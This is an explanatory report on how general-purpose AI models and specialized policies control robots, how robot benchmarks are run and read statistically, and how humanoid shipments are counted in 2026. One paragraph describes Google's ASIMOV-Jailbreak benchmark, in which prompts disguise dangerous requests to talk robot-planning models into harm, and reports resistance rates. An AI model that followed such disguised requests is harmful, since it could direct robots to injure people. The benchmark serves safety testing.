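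Practice on real robots is slow. An arm that needs 20 seconds per attempt, including putting the cable back, makes 4,320 attempts in a day without a break, while 4,096 simulated arms make almost as many if each tries once. Real practice therefore makes most sense for a policy that already succeeds most of the time, because it needs fewer attempts and its remaining failures are more likely to come from details the simulator has wrong, such as a latch that is stiffer in reality.

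## General-purpose AI models that plan for or control robots

The policies described so far learned movement from robot data, video of people or simulation. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a general-purpose model for work such as coding and operating a computer, but it can control a robot arm without further training. The following week, Thijs Simonian of OpenAI's robotics team connected it to a cheap arm and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a paintbrush. After five tries the painting was remarkably good, according to *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026).

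A general-purpose model can control a robot directly by choosing each movement or writing a program that moves the robot. It can also supervise a faster policy, such as GR00T 2, by choosing the policy's next step and checking the result.

### Choosing each movement

Suppose Astra controls an arm that has to put the cup in the sink. One loop goes like this:

1. Software around the model, often called a harness, sends Astra the camera images, the instruction and the gripper's present position.
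2. Astra replies with a target in numbers, for example 42 centimeters forward, 10 to the left and 15 above the counter, with the gripper open.
3. An inverse kinematics program works out which joint angles put the gripper there, and the motors turn the joints.
4. The cameras take new images. If the gripper has stopped beside the cup, Astra sends a corrected target.

The third step is ordinary geometry. For an arm with six joints, the program repeats

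Δq = J⁻¹ · Δx

until the gripper arrives. Here Δx is a small move of the gripper, Δq is the change in the joint angles, and J records how far the gripper moves when each joint turns slightly. Astra never deals with the joints, so the same model can drive another arm once someone replaces the inverse kinematics program. A GR00T model needs a new encoder and decoder and some post-training.

The loop works when small errors don't matter. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (机器之心, 2026) describes tests in which Astra put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20. The block can be several centimeters off and still land in the bowl. The puzzle piece needs small corrections while it touches the board, but Astra gets its next images only after the arm has moved.

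It is also slow and expensive. Putting a pen in a holder took four hours and cost $55 in one trial, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026).

### Writing a program

A model that writes code can do its slow reasoning before the robot moves, because the finished program runs without the model. NVIDIA released a framework for this, ASPIRE, in October 2026. To pick up a cup, for example, an AI agent writes a program that finds the cup in the image, chooses a grasp, plans a path around obstacles and closes the gripper. The robot runs the program while the framework records what the vision software detected, the grasps considered, the planned path and any collisions.

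If the cup falls, the agent checks the record to find out why. The vision software may have misidentified the kettle as the cup, or the arm may have been unable to reach the chosen grasp. The agent changes that part of the program, runs it again, and saves whatever works in a library of skills for later tasks.

NVIDIA put Astra into ASPIRE on the day of its release. By the next day, the combined system had reached 99% success on the 80 tasks of LIBERO-Pro and 100% on seven tasks from Robosuite and two from BEHAVIOR-1K, according to 量子位's *英伟达开源机器人Harness！接入GPT-6 Astra一夜刷爆所有基准* (2026). All three benchmarks are simulated, which suits this method especially well because the agent can fail as many times as it needs to find the error.

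Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has tested the approach on a real robot dog. It reported in June 2026 that, on the tasks people had completed, Claude Opus 4.7 working without human help was about 20 times as fast as the fastest human team had been less than a year earlier. But the model still struggled to make the dog move a beach ball precisely. That task requires quick reactions because the ball rolls away, while finding the right code for a camera or laser scanner is a programming problem.

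The saved code can also replace post-training. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests language models on a simulated Unitree G1, giving each model five practice attempts per task. The model then attempts the task in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it wrote during practice.

### How well direct control works

The best-known result comes from *Astranomy*, an NVIDIA study that Yang, Khetan and Zhang published in October 2026. They tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks. The table compares their result with two later ones.

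| Test | Setting | General-purpose model | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120 | Simulation | GPT-6 Astra, 74.8% | Specialized robot models, 51.0% |
| RoboDojo, 42 two-armed tasks | Simulation | Claude Fable 5.2, 64.9% | GPT-6 Astra, 29.8%; Fable 5.1, 27.6% |
| Ember-0, 16 two-armed tasks | Real robots | GPT-6.2 Astra, 41.2% | GPT-6 Astra, 19.6% |

Astra's success rate was 74.8% when it used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as an agent framework, and 66.3% when it generated the movements itself, according to 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*. The lower rate is still 15 percentage points above that of the specialized models. These success rates don't include waiting time. At the average of 18.56 seconds per decision, a task that took 20 decisions would include about six minutes of waiting.

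A simulator can hide the delay completely by pausing while the model computes. Anthropic does this in its tests of direct control to find out what the models could do if they were faster. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot team, 2026) reports that the robot maker Galbot also paused the simulator when it had Astra steer a simulated humanoid. Thirty seconds of movement took 250 calls to the model. The calls averaged 39.86 seconds each, so a real humanoid would have fallen during the first one, and they took 2 hours and 46 minutes in total.

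Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, the same day as GR00T 2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites "substantial progress on robotics evaluations". DoNews' *话痨”Fable 5.2* reports that Anthropic ran the RoboDojo tests itself and says Fable 5.2 beats most AI systems built to control robots. The 64.9% result covers only RoboDojo's simulated tasks, not its 18 tasks for real robots. Anthropic has shown Fable 5.2 using real robots to handle a Rubik's Cube, unscrew bottle caps and paint, but only on video and without success rates, 易 noted.

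DoNews lists the 64.9% as a score, which may not be the share of tasks completed. Either way, Fable's result more than doubled from one version to the next. RoboDojo grades models on generalization, memory, precision, long sequences of actions and open-ended instructions.

*Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) reports that an earlier evaluation of Astra on RoboDojo, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), found that Astra understood the tasks well but was limited in precise control. The earlier evaluation cautions that tests of direct control so far show that the approach is feasible, not that it can replace pretrained policies in general.

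The Ember-0 benchmark provides the best evidence from real robots. The robotics company XDOF ran each of its 16 tasks 30 times on YAM arms, and people labeled every bad grasp and collision. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra doubled the success rate GPT-6 Astra had reached two months earlier. It tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier trials. It still failed in nearly 60% of attempts overall, but XDOF expects the benchmark to become too easy for models soon.

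Comparisons between studies need care, because the harness (the interfaces and perception software that connect a model to a robot) can affect the result as much as a change of model. *JustRUA* (2026) lists five systems that each use their own harness. The difference between 66.3% and 74.8% on RoboLab-120 came from the harness alone.

### Supervising a faster policy

A supervising model is the planner at the top of the stack of controllers, so it makes only a few decisions per task. With GR00T 2 and the cup, the loop is:

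1. The supervisor breaks the instruction into steps, beginning with "grasp the cup".
2. It calls GR00T 2 with that step, much as a program calls a function, and GR00T 2 sends action chunks to the arm.
3. The supervisor checks the camera images to see whether the cup is in the gripper.
4. If it is, the supervisor calls the next step. If the cup has tipped over, the supervisor asks GR00T 2 to set it upright, or calls another tool, and then tries again.

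易 reported that in NVIDIA's toy-assembly test, GR00T 2 succeeded in 71 to 84 of 100 attempts on its own, depending on the toy, and in 97 to 98 with a reasoning model directing it.

Simple retries could explain a gain of that size. If a policy succeeds 71% of the time and each attempt is independent, its success rate rises to 92% with one retry and 98% with two. At 84%, a single retry raises it to 97%. The supervisor may therefore have added no skill in handling parts. It had to notice the failure and put the robot in a position to try again, which GR00T 2 didn't do reliably by itself. But retries take time, and they don't help if the first failure broke the part.

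A supervisor can also intervene before the robot moves. In one experiment that 数智前线 describes, a vision-language-action model proposed several movements and Astra reviewed them. The success rate rose from 5.83% to 25.83% without new demonstrations or retraining. Galbot instead had Astra bring the gripper to a good starting position and π0.5 take over. The pair reached 48% on a selection of RoboDojo tasks. It also succeeded in five of ten trials with a multi-fingered hand, while Astra alone had trouble coordinating the fingers.

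*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a model that Google built specifically for supervising, a high-level brain that hands the movements to any vision-language-action model. Developers register that model, a navigation program or Google Search as tools. Gemini Robotics ER 2 receives continuous video instead of single pictures, so it can plan the next step while the robot is still carrying out the current one. In a demonstration, it directed Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a bag of popcorn.

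ER 2 has the most difficulty estimating how far a task has progressed. Google divides each task into five bands of progress, and ER 2 chose the right band for 57.4% of video frames, compared with about 20% for blind guessing. It was better at identifying decisive moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If coffee pours at 50 milliliters a second, that error amounts to about 48 milliliters, or a fifth of a cup. ER 2 can therefore detect that the cup is full as a supervisor, but a faster policy has to stop the pour.

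Google reports that ER 2 directs tools better than its predecessor, ER 1.6, whether the tool is a real policy, a simulated one or a person controlling the robot remotely. Google doesn't compare ER 2 with an action model working alone, so NVIDIA's toy test is better evidence of what a supervisor adds.

### Whether specialized robot models will last

OpenAI expects general-purpose models to absorb much of robotics. In November it disbanded its stand-alone robotics team (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, Fortune). The robotics researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, and the hardware and applied staff joined the group that reports to Greg Brockman. The company told Fortune that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to build on its video generator, Sora, an approach similar to NVIDIA's with GR00T 2, but that Astra changed their minds. Guanya Shi,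 a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, interpreted the move as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

The move also has a financial explanation. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, is preparing for a possible stock market listing, and has closed other projects, including Sora. It still plans to show its own humanoid in 2027.

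The case that general-purpose models will absorb robot models rests mostly on how fast general-purpose models are improving. Astra's success on Ember-0 doubled in two months, and every company that improves a general-purpose model for coding or vision may also improve its robot control at no extra cost. Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, said in October that his greatest mistake had been not believing in AI enough. He predicted that GPT-7 might solve embodied AI next year. 数智前线 reported that investors in robot start-ups now ask whether a general-purpose model will replace the start-ups' products.

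Latency is the strongest objection to controlling robots with general-purpose models. A robot loading parts on a BMW line has a cycle of 37 seconds, and two Astra decisions at 18.56 seconds each would use all of it, leaving no time for movement. Faster computing will narrow the gap only gradually. Anthropic sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that generates text up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price. The same speed-up would bring Astra to about 7.4 seconds per decision, still 60 times as long as GR00T 2 Turbo takes. O'Shei (2026) adds in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* that a model in a distant data center depends on a network connection, which a factory can't accept for movements that affect safety.

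It is less clear how well general-purpose models handle touch and fine control. 数智前线 counts understanding touch among Astra's strengths, and *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* tests it along with depth perception. A model may well detect from a pressure reading that a grip is too loose, but too late to stop a wet cup from slipping, so the hand still needs its own fast force control. This control matters most in tasks like the puzzle piece, which had 2 successes in 20 attempts.

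General-purpose models have an advantage in unfamiliar situations. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026), an agent built on Astra scored 73.2% on short tasks, higher than all the post-trained policies in the comparison. Its success rate also varied least when the test conditions changed, and it carried out a new combined instruction that both policies failed.

Jim Fan, who leads NVIDIA's robotics research, has argued both sides. He called Astra's effect on robotics a "0 to 1 tsunami". At the GR00T 2 launch he joked that winter was coming for robot researchers, but ended the talk by saying that summer had arrived, because GR00T 2 can learn from human video and work under a general-purpose model. NVIDIA sells chips for both kinds of model, so it has little to lose from either outcome.

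The toy results favor this combination over either model alone, at least while general-purpose models remain slow. It leaves less room for start-ups that train robot models from scratch, since NVIDIA plans to give away the fast policy, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell the general-purpose models that supervise it. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, pointed out that these companies lack the data that firms with robots on factory floors collect from each site, such as how one customer's parts jam, which general datasets can't reproduce.

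## How robot models are tested and how well they do

In NVIDIA's toy-assembly test, which 易 reported, GR00T 2 succeeded in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts per toy when a reasoning model directed it. Developers publish many figures like this, but two laboratories can get very different ones for the same model on what sounds like the same task. Much of the difference comes from how they ran the test, and some of the rest comes from chance.

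### What a success rate depends on

A robot's success rate depends on how the test is set up. If the task is to put a cup in the sink and the cup always starts within a few centimeters of its place in the demonstrations, a policy can score well by repeating a memorized path. The same policy may fail most of the time if the cup can start anywhere on the counter. A mug from the training recordings is also an easier test than a wine glass the robot has never seen.

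The time limit also affects the measured success rate. Suppose each try takes 20 seconds and works 60% of the time. With a 20-second limit, the success rate is 60%. With a 60-second limit, the robot has time for three tries, and if they are independent, the success rate rises to 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 94%.

When a robot is tested on putting a cup in a sink, a person puts the cup back after each attempt. If that person knows which model is next, they may unintentionally place the cup where that model does well. The scorer also has to decide whether a cup lying on its side in the sink counts as a success. Many developers give partial credit for unfinished attempts, which raises the score. In NVIDIA's RoboLab benchmark, GR00T N1.6 completed 7.2% of its attempts but scored 17.1 out of 100 with partial credit.

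### How much chance is in the number

If a robot succeeds in a share p of n attempts, a common way to calculate the uncertainty is the Wilson interval,

[ p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 97 successes in 100, this gives a range of about 91.5% to 99%. The robot may therefore fail once in 100 attempts or once in 12, and the test can't tell which. GR00T 2 did worst without the reasoning model on a toy it assembled 71 times in 100, for which the interval is 61.5% to 79%. Chance can't explain a gap that wide.

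Ten trials give a much less precise estimate. In Yu and colleagues' charger test, the large model succeeded in nine of ten trials and the small one in four of ten. Their 95% confidence intervals, 60% to 98% and 17% to 69%, overlap.

Measuring small differences between good models takes many attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 95% of the time, a laboratory needs about 430 attempts with each. At two minutes per attempt, including the reset, that takes about 29 hours. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation between repeats of the same test, not for different lighting next week or for a developer who tried several versions of a model and reported the best.

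Cost keeps many tests small. The post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* on the robotics blog itcanthink describes a benchmark its author helped run at Meta, in which robots fetched objects in homes. About 60 teams entered the simulated part, and the organizers briefly tested three entries on a real robot.

### Simulated benchmarks

A simulator resets itself after every attempt and scores by a fixed rule, so testers can run thousands of attempts without a person resetting the scene or scoring the result. RoboLab-120 is the best documented of the current simulated benchmarks. A robot arm has to carry out 120 tasks, mostly picking things up and putting them down. The benchmark is meant for general policies that have not trained on those tasks. NVIDIA runs it, and at first its staff did all the testing, which made cheating hard but kept the number of models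 tested low, as itcanthink pointed out. NVIDIA later took submissions, but by early December 2026 it had paused them to revise the process.

The table gives success rates for some of the specialized robot models on NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard. Agents built on language models hold the top two places overall, with 86.0% and 57.1%.

| Model | Type | All tasks | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
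| Lakeside | World model | 51.0% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 51.6% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 46.2% | 46.9% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 42.9% | 49.1% | 28.2% |
| Cosmic | Motion planner with foundation models | 42.3% | 46.6% | 31.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 29.7% | 13.5% |
| DreamZero | World action model | 25.7% | 26.1% | 14.1% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 7.2% | 8.8% | 0% |

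Some of the gaps could be luck. BiMind v0.5 succeeded in only 35 more of its 1,200 attempts than Praxis-1, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The gap between either model and π0.5 is far too large to be luck. Progress has been quick. When itcanthink compared the leaderboards, NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Nano-Policy had just taken first place, ahead of π0.5. It scores 36.8%, and ten entries now rank above it.

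Neither world action models nor VLAs clearly lead, and older engineering still performs well. Cosmic has about 350 million parameters, a twentieth as many as FLUX 3 Action, and needs 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, compared with 69. It benefits somewhat from a depth camera, which FLUX 3 Action doesn't use.

Most of the robot models do worst when they have to stack an object, turn it over or work out how to use it. Lakeside succeeded in 30.7% of these attempts, compared with 47.3% when the instruction depended on an object's color, size or kind and 53.7% when it depended on counting or position. A few models, including BiMind v0.5 and DreamZero, were weakest at telling objects apart by color, size or kind, succeeding in 40.7% and 17.5% of attempts respectively. A policy that tends to reach for the nearest object, as the VLAs did in the DreamZero team's tests, would do badly on these tasks.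 All of the models are slow. The fastest moves its gripper at an average of 8 centimeters a second.

GR00T N1.6 did badly on RoboLab, NVIDIA's own benchmark, which suggests that NVIDIA didn't design the test around its model. GR00T 2 should do much better. Docca reported on 9 November that GR00T 2 ranked among the top three VLAs and world action models on RoboLab, RoboCasa365, RoboDojo and MolmoSpaces, with several first places, but gave no scores and did not say which benchmarks it led. GR00T 2 does not appear on RoboLab's public list. In early December, a model needed about 43% to rank third among VLAs and world action models on that list, or 46% if Lakeside counts as a world action model. Either score would be at least six times N1.6's, though the standings may have changed since the announcement.

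The other three benchmarks on NVIDIA's list test different skills:

- **RoboCasa365**, from a group led by the University of Texas at Austin, has 365 household tasks set in 2,500 simulated kitchens. The developers publish demonstrations for training and test models both on tasks that the demonstrations cover and on combinations that they don't.
- **RoboDojo** runs its 42 two-armed tasks in Isaac Sim. Its developers connected 30 policies to one common interface, so a laboratory has to adapt its model only once to test it in simulation and on RoboDojo's real robots. Claude Fable 5.2's 64.9% came from the simulated part.
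- **MolmoSpaces**, from Ai2, includes robots that move around a building as well as fixed arms. Its images are less realistic than RoboLab's. itcanthink found that systems combining conventional planning with foundation models did well there.

Stanford University's BEHAVIOR benchmark has much longer tasks. It includes 1,000 household activities, also simulated with NVIDIA's technology. Its 2025 challenge used 50 of them and provided 10,000 teleoperated demonstrations for training. A robot might have to walk through several rooms, collect objects and put them away, and dropping one object can make all the later steps fail. The winning team built on π0.5 and earned 26% of the available points, even though the scoring gave credit for partly finished tasks and the model had trained on the same 50 activities. Models have improved a good deal since then, but they still do worse on longer tasks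 in RoboLab. Almost every model in the table scored lower on complex tasks than on simple ones, often by a third or more.

### Benchmarks on real robots

Real benchmarks have to deal with the fact that no two laboratories have the same table, lighting and cups. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues stopped trying to standardize them in *RoboArena* (2025). A volunteer with a DROID robot, which is a Franka arm with a standard set of cameras, chooses a scene and an instruction, runs two policies on it one after the other, and records which did better. Software combines the results into a ranking, in the way that chess federations rank players who have never met. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that policy A beats policy B is

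P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means that A wins about 64% of the time.

Both policies face the same scene minutes apart, so a difficult scene hurts both equally. Atreya and colleagues ran more than 600 such comparisons of seven policies at seven universities and found that the method ranked the policies more accurately than conventional tests in one laboratory. With 21 possible pairs, each pair was compared fewer than 30 times on average. The ratings also show only which policy is better, so the top-rated policy can still fail most of its tasks.

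RoboArena depends on its volunteers being honest and thorough. According to itcanthink, some teams signed up to assess policies but often did not complete their assigned evaluations. A team can raise its model's rank by dropping the comparisons that model is losing. RoboArena now marks models that have few comparisons. One of them, a VLA from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, was competing for first place when itcanthink wrote. NVIDIA's preview model, GR00T N2, ranked first on RoboArena and MolmoSpaces in March 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and robotics leaders take physical AI to the real world*. Docca's list for GR00T 2 does not include RoboArena.

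RoboChallenge, by contrast, keeps the robots in one place. The Chinese company Dexmal and Hugging Face launched it in October 2025. Entrants run their models on their own computers and control the organizers' robot arms over the internet to perform 30 tabletop tasks. The organizers supply training demonstrations of the same tasks, so the benchmark measures how well a model learns a known task but gives little evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar ones. In January 2026, Spirit AI's Spirit v1.5 led with a success rate of about 50%.

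No model leads on every test. itcanthink concluded that the order of the top models keeps changing, and that older robot models, especially π0.5, stay competitive longer than older language models do. This is likely because Physical Intelligence trained π0.5 on tens of thousands of hours of good recordings from real robots, which newer entrants have not yet matched.

### Checking a simulator against real robots

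A simulated score is useful only if models that do well in the simulator also do well on a robot. SIMPLER, which researchers at several American universities and Google DeepMind published in 2024, set the usual method for checking this. They tuned the simulated arm until it followed the same paths as the real one, and placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects so the policy saw familiar images. They then ran the same policies in the simulator and on the real robot and compared the results.

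The first measure is the correlation r between simulated and real success rates, which is 1 if they rise together in a straight line. The second is mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For every pair of models that the simulator puts in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between their real success rates, and MMRV is the average of each model's largest penalty. Swapping a good model and a bad one therefore counts for much more than swapping two nearly equal ones. SIMPLER's developers found a strong correlation. The simulator also matched reality on which changes, such as new lighting, hurt the models most.

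Both measures can be calculated for three models. The DreamZero team tested them on a real Franka arm, with 40 attempts each on tasks new to the robot, and NVIDIA tested them in RoboLab.

| Model | Real arm | RoboLab |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 22.5% | 25.7% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| π0.5 | 7.5% | 28.0% |

RoboLab ranks DreamZero above N1.6, as the real test did, but gets the order of the other two pairs wrong. In the real test, DreamZero and π0.5 were 15 points apart, and N1.6 and π0.5 were 5 points apart. The largest penalties are therefore 15 for DreamZero, 5 for N1.6 and 15 for π0.5, and MMRV, their average, is about 12 points. The correlation is 0.09, close to zero.

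Three models are too few to show that a simulator is unreliable, and the difference between five and three successes in 40 attempts could easily be chance. The tasks also differed. The DreamZero team deliberately chose actions missing from the training recordings, while RoboLab consists largely of picking and placing, which π0.5 has been trained on extensively. The disagreement probably comes more from the choice of tasks than from RoboLab's physics. Either way, a high rank on one set of tasks gives a buyer only weak evidence about performance on another.

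NVIDIA says on the RoboLab page that RoboLab's ranking correlates strongly with RoboArena's ratings, but gives no figure. The claim covers the whole benchmark, and agreement on individual tasks may be much weaker. A strong correlation is also easier to get when the models' scores range from 3% to 50%, and it does not show that the simulator can correctly order the top models, which are a few points apart. PolaRiS, another simulated benchmark, also agrees well with results on real robots, according to itcanthink, but its developers chose the models once and do not update the results.

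*SO-101 Bench* (2026) describes a closer comparison using the SO-101, a cheap small arm. One copy of GR00T N1.6 was trained only on real recordings and tested on the real arm, while a second was trained only on simulated recordings and tested in a digital twin. The two were compared on 906 attempts matched by task, instruction and objects. People then labeled each failure in both settings as a misunderstood instruction, a failed grasp or bad placement, considering the causes in that order. The labels help because two success rates can agree by accident. If a simulated arm fails by dropping blocks and the real one fails by picking the wrong block, improving the grip in simulation will not help the real robot.

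### Small changes that break good scores

Many models, including π0 and Fast-WAM, score above 90% on LIBERO. But LIBERO's test scenes differ from its training scenes only by small shifts in the objects' starting positions. In 2025, two groups tested whether such scores reflect skill or memorization.

LIBERO-Plus altered one thing at a time, such as the camera's position, the robot's starting pose, the arrangement of the objects, the lighting or the wording of the instruction. Modest changes reduced success from 95% to below 30%, and changes to the camera and the robot's starting pose had the largest effect. Rewording the instruction hardly mattered because the models largely ignored it. Training and testing used the same few tasks, so the image alone was enough to identify the task.

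LIBERO-PRO changed the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings in its tests, and models that had scored above 90% fell to 0%. The models made the same grasping motion when the target object was replaced with an irrelevant one, and the same movements when the instruction was blank or scrambled.

Models from 2026 handle changes to objects or surroundings better, but the improvement depends on the type of system. Yu and colleagues' largest VLA kept about half of its score after such changes, while earlier models could fall to 0%. Scores drop much less when an AI agent writes programs to control the robot, because a program that finds the cup in the current image doesn't repeat a memorized path. GPT-6 Astra reached 99% on LIBERO-PRO this way, though it could revise its programs after each failure.

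Newer benchmarks build in such changes. RoboLab tests each task with instructions at three levels of detail. *RobotArena ∞* (Jangir et al., 2026) turns real scenes into simulated ones, systematically varies textures and object positions, and uses people's judgments of which of two policies did better. Because the tests run in simulation, nobody has to reset or supervise a real robot.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and uneven skill

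An average hides how much a model's success varies from task to task. Google's task-by-task results for Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA it released on 30 July 2026, show this variation clearly. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents the model as Google's first to control an entire humanoid, from walking to finger movements. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collects the figures from Google's chart.

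| Robot and hand | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2 humanoid, Sharpa hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Two Franka arms, two-finger grippers | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
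| | Sort tools into kits | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

Picking something up from the floor is harder than picking it up from a shelf because the robot has to crouch and balance while it reaches. Screwing in a light bulb is harder than unscrewing one because the robot has to line up the thread itself, and a slightly tilted bulb jams. When the robot unscrews a bulb, the socket already holds it straight.

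All five results for the Sharpa hands are multiples of 4%, as they would be if Google made 25 attempts at each task. With 25 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is 75% to 98% for unscrewing a bulb and 20% to 56% for screwing one in, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The intervals for the ziplock bag, the trash bag and the dustpan overlap almost entirely, so the results can't be used to rank those three tasks.

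Two-finger grippers did much better on precise work than the five-finger hands did on delicate work. Some of that advantage may come from the rest of the robot, since fixed industrial arms don't sway as a humanoid does. The tasks also differed, and some, such as tying a trash bag, don't suit a gripper. Five-finger hands can do precise work after enough training. GR00T 2, for example, installed memory modules with Sharpa hands in 85% of attempts. Humanoid.guide still sees a widening gap between dependable gripper work and unreliable work with human-like hands, and notes that all the figures in the comparison come from Google and haven't been independently tested.

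### What Gemini Robotics 2.5 improved

Google tested the next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on more than 200 tasks in November. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the robots worked 20% to 30% faster and that success rates rose by 30% to 100% in relative terms, depending on the type of task. A 100% rise would, for example, take a success rate from 40% to 80%.

Individual tasks improved by more than these averages. Success at closing the lid of a toolbox rose from 0% to 93%, moving a hanging mug to a table from 29% to 75%, and sweeping trash into a dustpan with a brush from 0% to 52%. The dustpan task was already at 32% in July's chart, so Google's later comparison must have used a different baseline model, robot or set-up, and the two charts can't be combined to measure progress on that task.

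Google also tests whether people can talk its robots into doing harm. Its ASIMOV-Jailbreak benchmark has several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous requests as normal ones. Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose model, resisted 99.5% of them, and the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that these scores are for the models that plan and supervise. They are not evidence about Gemini Robotics 2.5, which moves the arms.

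The most cited result for Gemini Robotics 2.5 is the 96% success rate from the Mercedes-Benz trial, in which an Apollo 2 humanoid sorted metal brackets. Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the robot's arms and hands, while a Gemini Robotics ER model tracked the workflow. 凤凰网科技 noted that Google did not disclose how many brackets the robot handled, how long the trial ran or how fast the production line moved. If the robot sorted 24 of 25 brackets correctly, its true success rate could be anywhere from 80% to 99%. If it sorted 960 of 1,000 correctly, the range would be 94.6% to 97%.

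## Where humanoid robots work today

Humanoids that do work like sorting brackets for Mercedes-Benz are still unusual. Most humanoids shipped in 2026 perform on stage, greet visitors, serve as research equipment or record training data. Published counts of shipments in the first half of the year range from 19,100 to more than 40,000.

### Counting the robots

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide between January and June, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. It attributes 9,700 of them to the Shanghai company AgiBot. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) puts AgiBot's share at 43.1%. More than 16,000 humanoids shipped in the third quarter, bringing Counterpoint's count for the year past 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

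Two other research firms gave figures below and above that one. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipments in the first half, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), and IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). Chinese industry bodies report far more. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 reported more than 40,000 from China, or 97% of the world total, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

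The research firms agree fairly well about the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, but much less about all other makers combined (last column, calculated by subtraction).

| First half of 2026 | Total | AgiBot | Unitree | All other makers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 | 4,800 |
| Counterpoint | 22,500 | 9,700 | 7,000 | 5,800 |
| IDC | 25,000 | 8,600 | 5,000 | 11,400 |

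If the committee's 40,000 is right, China's smaller makers shipped at least 23,000 robots in six months. China has more than 140 humanoid makers, so this isn't impossible, but the counts for individual firms give reason for doubt. For example, the alliance credits Leju Robotics with more than 2,000 robots in 2025, in a breakdown published by CNMRA, while CGTN (2026) put the figure between 150 and 500. Counterpoint counted 650 for Leju in the first half of 2026, enough to make it the world's fifth-largest maker.

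Liao (2026) pointed out in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* that the committee did not disclose how it counted. Counterpoint also published its totals without a definition. According to Unitree's stock market prospectus, the company built 5,716 humanoids in 2025 and shipped 5,511, but booked sales of only 5,215 because some customers had not yet accepted their robots. The highest figure is only 10% above the lowest, so differences between these measures can't explain why one total would be twice another. Poor estimates cause larger errors. CGTN's figure for Unitree that year was 4,200, about a quarter too low. That error put AgiBot first in CGTN's ranking, while Unitree was first in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

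Firms also differ over which robots to count. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China includes only sales to outside customers and leaves out prototypes, pre-order trials and internal use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Counting this way would miss most of Tesla's humanoids, which the company has kept for its own use. Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of the 16,000 humanoids installed in 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). That would be about 800 robots, compared with CGTN's 150 to 500. Counterpoint also counts robots without legs, such as AgiBot's G2, which has a human-like upper body on a wheeled base.

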